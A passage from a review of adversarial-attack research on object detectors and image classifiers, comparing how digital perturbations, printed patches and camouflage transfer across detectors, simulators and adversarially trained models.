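OSFD transferred better than CAA even though its changes to the images were less visible. The attacks' ε budgets can't be compared directly because ε limits different things in each, so Winter and colleagues also measured visible distortion with LPIPS, a score that compares two images by the features a classification network computes from them. A higher score means a more noticeable difference. OSFD from YOLOv3 scored 0.19 on average and CAA scored 0.31. By the team's rough observation, people hardly notice changes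 below 0.2 and can see artefacts above 0.3.

OSFD also transferred far better than CAA on a benchmark measure that suits CAA more than mAP does, the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. mAP may favour OSFD because CAA is designed to change labels, while OSFD is designed to cause any kind of error. On YOLOv3 the share of objects found and labelled correctly fell by 67.8% under CAA and 70.2% under OSFD. On DETR it fell by 28.7% and 66.7%, on YOLOX by 7.5% and 63.4%, and on DINO by 2.3% and 12.4%.

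That comparison leaves out FCOS and Mask R-CNN because the results that separate localisation from classification give both detectors the same figures in every column, including the clean ones. Their mAP results differ widely, so this is almost certainly a copying mistake, and neither row is safe to use until someone corrects it. The repeated figures probably belong to FCOS, because they show more damage from OSFD computed on Faster R-CNN than from OSFD computed on Mask R-CNN, which matches the mAP results for FCOS and contradicts those for Mask R-CNN.

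OSFD's advantage probably comes from attacking features instead of final labels, which makes it less dependent on the details of the source detector's head. The benchmark does not prove this, since CAA and OSFD also differ in their optimisation steps and in how they vary the image during the attack.

CAA's results on its source model, YOLOv3, are a poor guide to the best ε for transfer. Raising ε from 10 to 30, which allows more distortion, increased the drop on YOLOv3 only from 83.8% to 92.1%, but it increased the average drop on the five detectors that CAA had not used from about 10% to 25%.

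### Do attacks fail on transformers?

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their results support this for DINO, but not for transformers in general. Three of their seven detectors contain a transformer. DETR has one after a convolutional backbone, Mask R-CNN has one in its backbone, and DINO has transformers both in its backbone and after it.

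DETR had no special protection against transferred attacks. OSFD cut its mAP by about 90% whichever source model was used, and the version from Faster R-CNN cut it from 80.3% to about 5%. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR all have a ResNet-50 backbone, which makes them especially useful to compare. OSFD from YOLOv3 cut mAP by 90.7% for Faster R-CNN, 92.6% for FCOS and 89.5% for DETR, so replacing a convolutional head with a transformer made hardly any difference. CAA did more damage to DETR than to FCOS.

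Mask R-CNN with its Swin-T backbone also remained vulnerable. OSFD attacks computed on a convolutional detector lowered its mAP by 77.6% to 85.5%, and those computed on Mask R-CNN itself lowered it by 99.4%. CAA and EBAD hardly affected Mask R-CNN, but they affected YOLOX even less. YOLOX is entirely convolutional, so something other than a transformer must have protected it.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) also reports successful transfer from a YOLO model to a transformer. Adversarial images computed on the large YOLOv8x had a success rate of 73.61% against a detector based on the Swin transformer, compared with 80.44% against Faster R-CNN and 84.37% against RetinaNet. The older attack DAG reached only 16.23% in the same kind of test. These success rates are not comparable with the mAP drops above, but they also suggest a modest difference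 between transformers and convolutional networks.

This leaves DINO, whose mAP fell by only 15% to 40% under OSFD. Even after the most damaging version it kept an mAP of about 54%. At least four features could explain this:

- The backbone is larger than any other in the benchmark.
- The head uses an improved form of DETR's object queries.
- Its training includes practice on distorted boxes.
- Its clean mAP of 89.6% is the highest of the seven.

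The benchmark cannot separate the effects of these features because no other detector lacks only one of them. Tests of DINO with a ResNet-50 or Swin-T backbone, and of Faster R-CNN with Swin-L, would show how much the backbone contributes. To measure the effect of the distorted boxes, researchers would also need to train the same DINO with and without them.

Attacks may transfer better between detectors with similar backbones. DINO lost the most to the version of OSFD computed on Mask R-CNN, the only other detector with a Swin backbone. The drop was 40.2%, compared with 27.3% for the YOLOv3 version and 15.4% for the Faster R-CNN version. Three other targets show a similar pattern. FCOS and DETR, which have ResNet-50 backbones, lost the most to the attack from Faster R-CNN, which has one too. YOLOX, a descendant of YOLOv3, lost the most to the attack from YOLOv3. FCOS and DETR are therefore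 exceptions to Winter and colleagues' claim that YOLOv3 is the best source for every target except DINO.

A related backbone therefore seems to help OSFD, although sharing VGG16 did not help TOG or UEA. OSFD disturbs features directly, which may explain why it differs from TOG, but UEA was meant to do the same. Four targets and one attack are too few to establish a rule. An attacker who expects a Swin-based detector should still try a Swin-based source, and a tester should do so before calling such a detector robust.

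The benchmark also includes no attacks computed on DINO or DETR. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the newer detectors may look robust partly because every attack on them came from another model. An attacker with DINO's weights can still fool it, as Jayasundara and colleagues did with their attention attack.

The transferred version of EBAD lowered DETR's mAP by 54%, while Nguyen and colleagues measured a drop of only 8% from an earlier white-box attack, which had full access to the model. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark's larger budget (30 rather than 10), different photographs and looser definition of mAP.

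### Attacks computed on DETR

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, studied transfer in the other direction. They computed attacks on four versions of DETR, two with ResNet-50 backbones and two with the deeper ResNet-101. One model in each pair used a finer feature grid. They tested every attack on all four DETRs and on one Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, using 5,000 photographs from COCO and 1,871 street scenes from KITTI, a dataset for self-driving car research.

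They measured transfer by comparing the average precision (AP) that the two models lost:

$$\text{transfer rate}=\frac{\text{AP lost by the target}}{\text{AP lost by the source}}.$$

Within the DETR family, the transfer rate was usually high, between 56% and 109% on COCO. From DETR to Faster R-CNN it was roughly 44% to 71%, which Nazeri and colleagues describe as limited transfer. They also conclude that the single-step fast gradient sign method transferred best to Faster R-CNN.

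The second conclusion depends on the choice of measure. An attack that does little damage to its source has a small number at the bottom of the fraction, so even modest damage to the target gives a high rate. The table shows this for four attacks computed on DETR with ResNet-50. The last column is the loss on the source multiplied by the transfer rate. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small change that still causes the error, and the last attack is one that Nazeri and colleagues designed for DETR:

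| Attack | AP lost by DETR | Transfer rate | AP lost by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.127 | 66.9% | 0.085 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.325 | 54.8% | 0.178 |
| C&W | 0.315 | 66.7% | 0.210 |
| Attack designed for DETR | 0.336 | 43.5% | 0.146 |

The fast gradient sign method has the highest transfer rate but does the least damage to Faster R-CNN, so an attacker would prefer C&W or projected gradient descent. The attack designed for DETR uses errors from every layer of DETR's decoder, the part of the transformer that turns object queries into boxes. It was the most damaging attack on DETR but the third most damaging on Faster R-CNN, which has no such decoder.

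Calling this transfer limited is a matter of judgement, because a Faster R-CNN of this kind normally has an AP of around 0.4 on COCO, and a loss of 0.210 would be about half of that.

On KITTI the transfer rates to Faster R-CNN were higher, between 72% and 106%, but these rates can also mislead, because Faster R-CNN had more AP to lose. After retraining on KITTI, it had a clean AP of 0.553, while the DETR models had between 0.352 and 0.383. Under projected gradient descent computed on DETR with ResNet-50, the transfer rate was 77.6%, but Faster R-CNN lost about 0.26 AP, or 47% of its clean AP, while DETR itself lost 88%. The relative loss of Faster R-CNN was therefore probably about the same on KITTI as on COCO.

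The choice of backbone made no consistent difference here. Attacks made on DETRs with ResNet-50 transferred no better to Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 than attacks made on DETRs with ResNet-101. These attacks calculate their loss from DETR's final or intermediate predictions, so the result does not contradict the pattern for OSFD.

Nazeri and colleagues did not compute attacks on Faster R-CNN and test them on DETR. Winter and colleagues covered that direction in their benchmark and found very strong transfer with OSFD. The two studies used different attacks, so we cannot tell from them which direction is easier.

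### Patches between YOLO and Faster R-CNN

Patches need separate evidence because an attacker can change their pixels much more but controls only a small area. The patches that Hoory and colleagues displayed on a car failed completely on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. *DePatch* (2024) reports a smaller gap between the YOLO and R-CNN series. Its patches, which hide people, transferred very well within each series but less well between the two.

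*DePatch* suggests that R-CNN detectors are harder to evade because they consider many more candidate boxes, all of which the attacker has to suppress to hide a person. This is plausible for vanishing attacks, but the experiment did not vary the number of boxes while keeping the rest of the detector the same. DETR would be a useful extra test because it considers far fewer candidates than YOLO or R-CNN detectors. If the explanation is right, DETR should be easier to hide from than Faster R-CNN.

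Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, present a patch called TriPatch. Its loss has three main parts, which lower the detector's confidence for people, move the predicted boxes away from them and interfere with non-maximum suppression. The idea is that a detector can compensate for an attack that disrupts only one of these stages. They made patches on seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, and tested every patch on all eight detectors.

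Yan and colleagues' most striking results are an mAP of 0.89% on YOLOv2 and 28.40% on Faster R-CNN, on the INRIA Person photographs. Both are white-box results, from patches made on the same model they attack, so they are not evidence of transfer. They do indicate that this Faster R-CNN is harder to hide from than YOLOv2, even for an attacker who knows its weights. Yan and colleagues also define mAP unusually, treating everything the detector found in the clean photograph as correct, so every detector starts at 100%, whatever its real accuracy.

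The transfer results are harder to use because the table's labels and the text describing it disagree about whether the rows or the columns list the source models. The text is more plausible, because if the labels were right, patches from six of the seven YOLO models would work better on Faster R-CNN than its own patch does. Bayer and colleagues did find such a case with YOLO-NAS, but it would be a remarkable result, and Yan and colleagues don't mention it.

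If the text is right, Faster R-CNN's mAP on INRIA was between 32% and 44% with patches from the YOLO models, compared with 28.40% with its own. On COCO it was between 14% and 24%, compared with 8.31%. This would mean the patches lost some strength between detector families but remained effective. Part of the effect may come from covering people up. The comparison can't rule this out because it includes five earlier attacks but no plain patch of the same size.

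Knowing the target does not always give the attacker an advantage. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a patch attack on detectors that combine an ordinary photograph with an infrared one. On a collection of vehicles seen from drones, the success rates, rounded to whole percentages, were:

| Target | Patch made on YOLOv8 | Patch made on C2Former | Patch made on COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
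| YOLOv8 | 89% | 83% | 78% |
| C2Former | 91% | 91% | 87% |
| COMO | 59% | 64% | 64% |

Success depended more on which detector was attacked than on which one the patch was made on. Every patch succeeded on C2Former in 87% to 91% of cases and on COMO in 59% to 64%. The patch made on COMO worked better on the other two detectors than on COMO itself. All three detectors need the ordinary and infrared images to match, and the attack disrupts that match, which may explain why it transfers so well. Single-camera detectors do not have this weakness, so the result gives little evidence about them.

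### Detectors that take text prompts

All the detectors in these experiments recognise a fixed list of classes. Open-vocabulary detectors search for whatever the user describes in words. Grounding DINO, for example, combines DINO's design with training that links text to regions of an image. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites both Grounding DINO and work on backdoor attacks against open-vocabulary detectors. Backdoor attacks tamper with a model's training so that a trigger later causes errors. This is a different threat from transferring an image between untampered models.

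DINO's resistance to transferred attacks may not extend to Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO's scores depend on the text prompt as well as the image, so an attack that keeps it from detecting a person when the prompt is "person" could fail when the prompt is "pedestrian" or "man in a red coat". Researchers testing transfer to such detectors therefore have to vary the prompt as well as the source model.

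## What happens when physical attacks are tested on dozens of detectors?

When researchers test physical attacks on many detectors under controlled conditions, most attacks are weaker than first reported. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of this kind, tested 23 attacks on 48 detectors in a driving simulator. Some patterns painted on cars hid the cars from certain detectors most of the time but barely affected other detectors. Patterns meant to hide people mostly failed.

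### Why photographs are hard to compare

Anyone can repeat a digital attack exactly by adding the same perturbation to the same image, but a printed patch needs a new photograph for every trial, and the light, angle and distance change between photographs. If one patch is photographed in the sun and the next in shade, the lighting may explain part of the difference in their results.

Within one study, researchers can show every detector the same photographs, so differences in the photographs can't explain differences in the results. Comparisons across studies lack this control. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues explain in *REAP* (2023) that each team uses its own angles, distances and lighting, and sometimes a different printer. Most teams also take too few photographs to support statistical conclusions.

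### Patches on posters and sweatshirts

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, carried out an early systematic study of transfer, first digitally and then with real prints. They optimised patches to hide people from YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. One version, C4, proposes regions from a single feature grid, while the other, FPN, uses grids at several scales. The table gives the average precision for people in COCO photographs, in percent:

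| Patch | Faster R-CNN (C4) | Faster R-CNN (FPN) | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN (C4) | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The YOLOv2 patch did slightly more damage to both versions of Faster R-CNN than the patches made for them did. Bayer and colleagues later found something similar with YOLO-NAS in their 28-detector matrix. Patches transferred less well in the other direction. The C4 patch lowered YOLOv3's score only 8 points more than a grey rectangle did.

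The team also retrained each detector from scratch. The YOLOv2 patch worked just as well on the retrained YOLOv2, but the YOLOv3 patch worked less well on the retrained YOLOv3, which scored 36.1%, twice the original's score with the patch. The patches also worked on photographs from VOC and INRIA Person, including against detectors trained on VOC.

The evidence for transfer between classes is less clear. On VOC, the patch made to hide people lowered the score for buses from 82.9% to 13.5%, while the patch made to hide buses lowered it to 18.4%. But grey rectangles alone lowered it to 26.9%. For horses, the grey rectangle lowered the score to 22.7%, further than the patch made to hide horses did (27.9%).

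Wu and colleagues tested physical attacks by taking 630 photographs of people with and without posters at 15 locations. They took another 360 photographs of a person in printed or ordinary clothes at ten locations. An attack fully succeeded if the detector drew no box for the person. The posters lowered accuracy, but less than the digital patches had. An upside-down YOLOv2 patch worked poorly, so the exact pattern mattered, not just its colours and shapes.

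Sweatshirts printed with patterns designed to fool YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector in about half of the photographs, but worked poorly against other detectors. Each shirt appears in only 40 photographs, so even if these were independent, the margin of error on a rate of 50% would be about 15 percentage points.

The ranking of detectors also changed between posters and clothes. FCOS was the most vulnerable to posters but resisted the clothes quite well. The team suggests this is because printed shirts look more like the ordinary clothes in FCOS's training photographs than posters do. Testing with posters alone would have given a misleading picture of FCOS's robustness.

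To find out why printed patches work less well than digital ones, the team made "paper dolls", printed photographs of people with small paper patches laid on top. The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than on the posters, even though the dolls closely reproduced the digital images. The team therefore attributed most of the loss in effectiveness to the camera, including its processing, pixelation and compression.

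### 48 detectors in a simulator

Lian and colleagues avoided differences between photographs by using CARLA, an open driving simulator. They applied each pattern to the surface of a simulated car or person and rendered the same set of scenes every time. The set combined three objects, ten weather conditions, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations:

$$3\times10\times2\times8\times5\times3=7{,}200\ \text{images per attack}.$$

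Control sets showed the same objects unaltered or covered in random noise. The team ran over 8,000 evaluations, including smaller experiments that varied one or two conditions at a time.

Their main score is recall, which they argue suits these attacks better than mAP because the share of missed objects is 1 − recall. The attack success rate is the relative loss of recall. ACTIVE, a camouflage pattern for cars, reduced Faster R-CNN's recall from 84.6% to 26.8%, so its success rate was 1 − 26.8/84.6 = 68%.

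The choice of score makes a large difference. The table gives recall and mAP for cars, in percent:

| Detector | Recall: clean | Recall: random noise | Recall: ACTIVE | mAP: clean | mAP: random noise | mAP: ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| VarifocalNet | 97.7 | 80.2 | 48.6 | 87.4 | 47.2 | 20.5 |
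| DINO | 97.5 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 78.0 | 35.1 | 23.6 |
| EfficientNet | 97.7 | 97.4 | 91.2 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 50.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |

(VarifocalNet is a one-stage detector. "EfficientNet" here means RetinaNet with an EfficientNet backbone.)

Lian and colleagues report that some car patterns, such as ACTIVE, exceed 70% success while others stay below 20%. ACTIVE passes 70% on several detectors when success is measured by mAP, but by recall the highest rate is about 69%, for ACTIVE on DETR.

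DINO looks robust by recall but not by mAP. The team describe the 50 in mAR50 and mAP50 as a confidence threshold, but it normally refers to an IoU of 0.5. In the standard calculation, recall counts a correct box however low its confidence. DINO may therefore have drawn boxes around the painted cars, but with lower confidence than many of its false detections. A user who discards low-confidence boxes would then miss those cars.

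This DINO has a ResNet-50 backbone, unlike the version with a large Swin backbone that resisted transferred attacks well in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. ACTIVE removed 70% of its mAP, compared with 59% for RetinaNet with the same backbone. The two benchmarks use very different attacks, but this result suggests that DINO's head and training don't make it robust by themselves.

Much of the damage also came from covering the car with an unusual texture, whatever the pattern. Random noise removed 56% of DETR's recall, compared with 69% for ACTIVE. On Faster R-CNN, the noise did far more damage than 3D²Fool, a pattern designed to mislead depth estimation; 3D²Fool left recall at 75.2%. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, saw a similar effect when they inserted patches into drone photographs. A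 random patch lowered the mAP of a small YOLOv5 from 0.66 to 0.40, and an optimised one lowered it to 0.11.

### Which detectors resisted

Lian and colleagues found that EfficientNet, RTMDet (a fast one-stage detector) and the YOLO models they tested (YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 and YOLOX) resisted most attacks. This result doesn't cover the newest YOLO versions. DDQ, a relative of DETR, also did well when measured by recall, but the ACTIVE attack cut its mAP from 80.9% to 45.7%.

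High accuracy on clean images did not guarantee robustness. VarifocalNet and RTMDet had almost the same clean mAP for cars, 87.4% and 87.5%, but under the ACTIVE attack VarifocalNet scored 20.5% and RTMDet 62.5%. Clean accuracy still gave some indication of robustness, since DETR had the lowest clean recall and was also one of the most fragile detectors.

The benchmark can't show that the YOLO design itself provides the protection, because the YOLO models and RTMDet had trained for 300 to 500 passes through COCO, while Faster R-CNN, VarifocalNet and DINO had trained for only 12. But long training can't be the whole explanation, since DETR had 150 passes and still did very badly.

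The 48 detectors also overlap in design, since ten are versions of Faster R-CNN and six are versions of RetinaNet. Four of the RetinaNets had the same short training but different backbones, which makes them useful to compare. ACTIVE removed 59% of the mAP with ResNet-50, 57% with the small transformer PVT, 43% with EfficientNet and 42% with the newer transformer PVTv2. The loss clearly depended on the backbone, but not simply on whether it was a transformer.

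Even the robust detectors had weaknesses. In a smaller experiment with 100 images per pattern, the team varied only the camera's elevation angle. ACTIVE reduced recall from 100% to 74% for YOLOv5 and to 64% for YOLOv8. With random noise, recall stayed at 100% for YOLOv5 and fell to 92% for YOLOv8. The main experiment used only two elevation angles, so its averages can hide such weaknesses.

### People and traffic signs

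Attacks on person detection mostly had success rates below 20%. For ten of these attacks, the reported median success rate across all 48 detectors ranged from 0% to 7%. Some rates were negative, meaning that a detector found more people with the pattern than without it.

These rates were low even though the team helped the attacks by spreading flat patches over the whole body. The detector CornerNet found 87% of people without the strongest pattern, AdvTexture, compared with 81% when the pattern covered only the front of the body and 74% when it covered the whole body.

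The team suggest that car patterns work better because their designers optimised them on three-dimensional objects seen from many directions, while most patterns for people are flat patches. But the choice of attacks also affects the comparison. AdvPattern was designed to fool systems that recognise the same person across cameras, and the team list the classification dataset ImageNet as the training data for AdvCam. The median rates of 2% and 0% for these two attacks are therefore weak evidence about attacks made for person detectors.

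Three attacks on traffic signs had little effect in a smaller test, where none lowered any detector's recall by more than 8%. YOLOv8 lost the most, though it was one of the detectors that had resisted the car patterns well.

### Why the results fall short of the original papers

Lian and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between their results and the published ones. The detectors in the benchmark may be more robust than those in the original tests, and the simulated scenes may be harder for the attacks. When the team repeated three car attacks on three detectors without rain, snow, fog, night or long distances, their results came within two points of the published ones.

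The table compares the results for ACTIVE. The team don't name the score behind the first two columns, so the table gives both mAP and recall for the full benchmark, all in percent:

| Detector | Published | Simplified scenes | Full benchmark: mAP | Full benchmark: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 23 | 23 | not included | not included |
| YOLOv7 | 42 | 41 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| PVT | 52 | 51 | 35.5 | 82.7 |

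The gap for YOLOv7 can't be due to a newer detector, because the detector is the same throughout. The varied scenes seem to have weakened the attack. PVT's recall fits this explanation, but its mAP does not, because ACTIVE reduced it more in the full benchmark than in the simplified scenes.

The other explanation also has some support. In the simplified scenes, YOLOv7 scored higher against ACTIVE than the older YOLOv3 did, although that may partly depend on which detector the pattern was made for. Separating the two effects would require testing the older detectors in the full set of scenes and the newer ones in the simplified set. The benchmark does neither systematically, and it has no YOLOv3 results for the full set. It is also unclear whether the team chose the simplified conditions in advance or adjusted them until the figures matched.

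The "invisibility cloak" sweatshirts hid their wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs, but the pattern's median success rate in the simulator was 5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't mean that the original result was wrong. YOLOv2 is not among the 48 detectors, and Wu and colleagues had already found that the sweatshirts transferred poorly to other detectors. They also counted a person as missed when the box fell below a confidence threshold, while the simulator's recall may include such boxes.

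### Simulated patches in real photographs

Hingun and colleagues object that simulators sacrifice realism and that building varied scenes takes a lot of work. Their benchmark uses real street photographs containing 14,651 traffic signs and simulates only the patch. For each sign, the team calculated how to tilt and stretch a patch to match the sign's position, and how to adjust the patch's contrast and brightness to match the light.

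They tested Faster R-CNN, DINO and YOLOF, a one-stage detector that uses a single feature grid and is not part of the YOLO series. The attacks were white-box, with one patch for each type of sign. An attack succeeded if the detector had found the original sign but missed or mislabelled the patched one. For comparison, the team also pasted computer-drawn signs onto photographs, as earlier researchers had often done. The table gives the success rates in percent:

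| Patch size | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Drawn signs | 73.1 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| 10 × 10 inches | Real signs | 39.2 | 38.9 | 28.0 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Drawn signs | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Real signs | 82.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |

With the small patch, YOLOF looks considerably weaker than Faster R-CNN on drawn signs, but the two are equally vulnerable on real signs. DINO's advantage disappears with the large patches. The team conclude that patch attacks are less of a threat than researchers had believed, which fits the results for the small patch much better than those for the large ones.

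Lighting explained much of the difference. When the team stopped matching the patch to the light in each photograph, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Adjusting the angle had less effect.

### Is a simulator close enough to the street?

Lian and colleagues defend their simulator by inviting readers to pick out the simulated pictures from a set of realistic street scenes, all of which are simulated. But an image that convinces people may affect a detector differently from a photograph, and the benchmark has no photographs of real painted cars to check this.

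As a physical check, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a real patch, and compared the real patches with their simulated ones. They used this comparison to choose the methods that best reproduced the patch's position and colours. The comparison did not test whether detectors make the same mistakes on real and simulated patches.

The simulator's results are most reliable for comparing attacks under identical conditions and least reliable for estimating how often an attack would work outdoors. The results with paper dolls suggest that real cameras weaken patterns in ways a clean rendering may miss, so the simulator could overstate how well an attack works. It could also understate how well an attack works if it was optimised for real cameras and fabrics.

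Tests with real prints can settle this if they include several detectors and several kinds of object. Schack and colleagues tested only two YOLO versions in one indoor scene. Wu and colleagues tested more detectors on photographs from more places, although those detectors are now old. In their tests, FCOS was the most vulnerable detector when the pattern was on a poster but fairly robust when it was on a shirt, so a simulator's ranking of detectors for painted cars may not hold for printed clothes.

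## What changes when the target has been trained to resist attack?

Adversarial training can protect a model from transferred attacks far more than changing its architecture does. In tests on image classifiers, several attacks that fooled an ordinary model on most images fooled a defended one on fewer than 4%. Some of this protection disappears when the attacker also computes the attack on a defended model. The large detector comparisons in the earlier sections used ordinarily trained detectors, so they compare architectures at only one robustness level.

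### Robustness level as a second axis

Two copies of ResNet-50 have the same layers but can have very different robustness levels, depending on how they were trained.

In the first-order account of transfer, the target's loss rises in proportion to the length of its gradient and to the cosine between that gradient and the source's. Adversarial training directly reduces the length. If the training budget ε limits the total length of the perturbation and is small, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient. The training objective is then roughly

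$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x,\theta,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,\theta,y)\|\big].$$

The second term penalises large gradients, and a larger ε increases the penalty. The objective does not constrain the gradient's direction, but a model that stops relying on fragile patterns in the image may have a gradient that points in a different direction from an ordinary model's.

In the earlier example, with a budget of 0.5, a gradient of length 4 and a cosine of 0.1, a white-box attack raised the loss by 2.0 and a transferred one by 0.2. If adversarial training shortens the target's gradient to 1 and lowers the cosine to 0.02, the white-box rise falls to 0.5, a quarter of what it was, and the transferred rise falls to 0.01, a twentieth of what it was. A tester who used only the transferred attack would greatly overestimate how much the training had helped. If a source with similar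 training had a cosine of 0.2, its attack would raise the loss by 0.1, ten times as much as the attack from the ordinary source.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured the cosine between two models' gradients on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average was 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 source and an ordinary VGG-16 target. It was 0.131 when only the target had adversarial training, and 0.178 when both models did. In this test, adversarially training the target barely reduced its alignment with an ordinary source, but a source with similar training aligned better. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using much more robust models. Robust targets aligned better with robust sources than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

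### Thirteen attacks on defended classifiers

Djilani and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by how well they withstand AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed each pixel to change by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. The success rate is the share of photographs for which the attack changes the model's label.

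Nine of the thirteen attacks only need a source model. Among them are LGV, which collects several versions of the source by training it further, and GHOST, which randomly varies the source's internal connections at each step. The other four attacks also send images to the target and use its answers:

- **BASES** attacks several source models at once and adjusts their weights according to the target's answers.
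- **TREMBA** trains a network on source models to generate perturbations, then searches for one that fools the target.
- **Square** changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, without any source model.
- **SignFlip** randomly reverses parts of a perturbation, also without a source model.

LGV's success rate is 87.39% against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.17% against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, so the drop reflects a change of architecture as well as training. When both targets are ResNet-50s, the rate falls from 90.11% to 1.33% according to one of the paper's tables, or 2.92% according to another. Either way, the defence stops nearly all of the attacks. The success rate of BASES falls from 81.08% to 2.83%, and that of TREMBA from 89.56% to 3.56%.

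Stronger attacks of the same kind regained only part of the lost success rate. With pixel changes of up to 16, LGV succeeded on about 15% of photographs against the defended ResNet-50, and TREMBA on about 33%. Both succeeded on over 99% against the ordinary ResNet-50. Running the source-only attacks for five times as many steps made little further difference.

### How much do architecture and size matter?

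The abstract counts eight defended models, but the results cover nine. Three of them are ResNets with standard adversarial training. Another four combine it with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining. Two of these four are ConvNeXts, which are convolutional, and two are Swin transformers. The table gives success rates in percent, with LGV and BASES computed on ordinary source models:

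| Target | Training | AutoAttack | LGV | BASES | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 50.53 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 20.58 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial | 43.84 | 2.92 | 2.83 | 16.05 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Standard adversarial | 42.87 | 2.58 | 2.35 | 15.09 |
| ConvNeXt-B | With heavy augmentation | 28.01 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 8.90 |
| Swin-B | With heavy augmentation | 27.14 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 8.71 |
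| ConvNeXt-L | With heavy augmentation | 25.95 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 8.56 |
| Swin-L | With heavy augmentation | 25.98 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 8.65 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that architecture and size have limited influence among models with the same kind of defence. The four heavily augmented models support this well. The convolutional networks and transformers among them have almost the same success rates in every column, even though the large versions have more than twice as many parameters as the base versions.

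The evidence from the ResNets is weaker. The transferred attacks, LGV and BASES, succeed on fewer than 3% of photographs at every model size, so they reveal little about which sizes are more robust. More successful attacks do show a difference. AutoAttack's success rate falls by about 8 percentage points from the smallest ResNet to the largest, and Square's falls by about 5.

AutoAttack succeeds on 42.87% of photographs against WideResNet-50-2 and 28.01% against ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-B is larger, with 89 million parameters to WideResNet-50-2's 69 million, but size alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. ConvNeXt-B's newer training methods probably explain much of it, though the two architectures also differ.

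The ranking of defended models can depend on the source model used to compute the attack. One defended model combines a robust Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXt. AutoAttack succeeds against it on only 25.48% of photographs, the lowest rate among the nine models. But BASES, computed on ordinary source models, succeeds against it on 4.77%, about twice its rate against the small defended ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ConvNeXt is responsible, because it resembles the source models.

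### Robust sources for robust targets

An attacker can download defended models and use them as sources. To test this, Djilani and colleagues computed attacks on two versions of WideResNet-101-2, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. BASES and TREMBA need several source models, so their robust versions also used the defended Swin-B. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the eleven attacks:

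| Target | GHOST, ordinary source | GHOST, robust source | BASES, ordinary sources | BASES, robust sources | LGV, ordinary source | LGV, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.36 | 17.95 | 81.08 | 17.94 | 87.39 | 81.34 |
| ResNet-18, defended | 1.13 | 14.15 | 2.36 | 11.95 | 2.17 | 2.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L, defended | 0.48 | 9.23 | 1.16 | 12.02 | 1.05 | 1.60 |
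| Swin-L, defended | 0.53 | 8.16 | 1.26 | 12.55 | 1.10 | 1.57 |

Robust sources raised attack success against defended targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points (the paper also gives 6.42), but lowered it by an average of 35.19 points against the ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained therefore has to guess which kind of source to use, or try both.

The choice of source greatly changes how much better the defended models look. The ordinary ResNet-50 is about 93 times as easy to fool as the defended Swin-L when GHOST runs on an ordinary source, but only about twice as easy when it runs on a robust one. Neither ratio is the true difference in robustness, because each source favours a different target.

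BASES's success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, which may partly reflect a shared design. One of its robust sources, Swin-B, is a smaller version of Swin-L from the same developers, with the same kind of training. GHOST's success rate also rose, from 0.53% to 8.16%, with a convolutional network as its robust source, so similar robustness seems to help even when the architectures differ.

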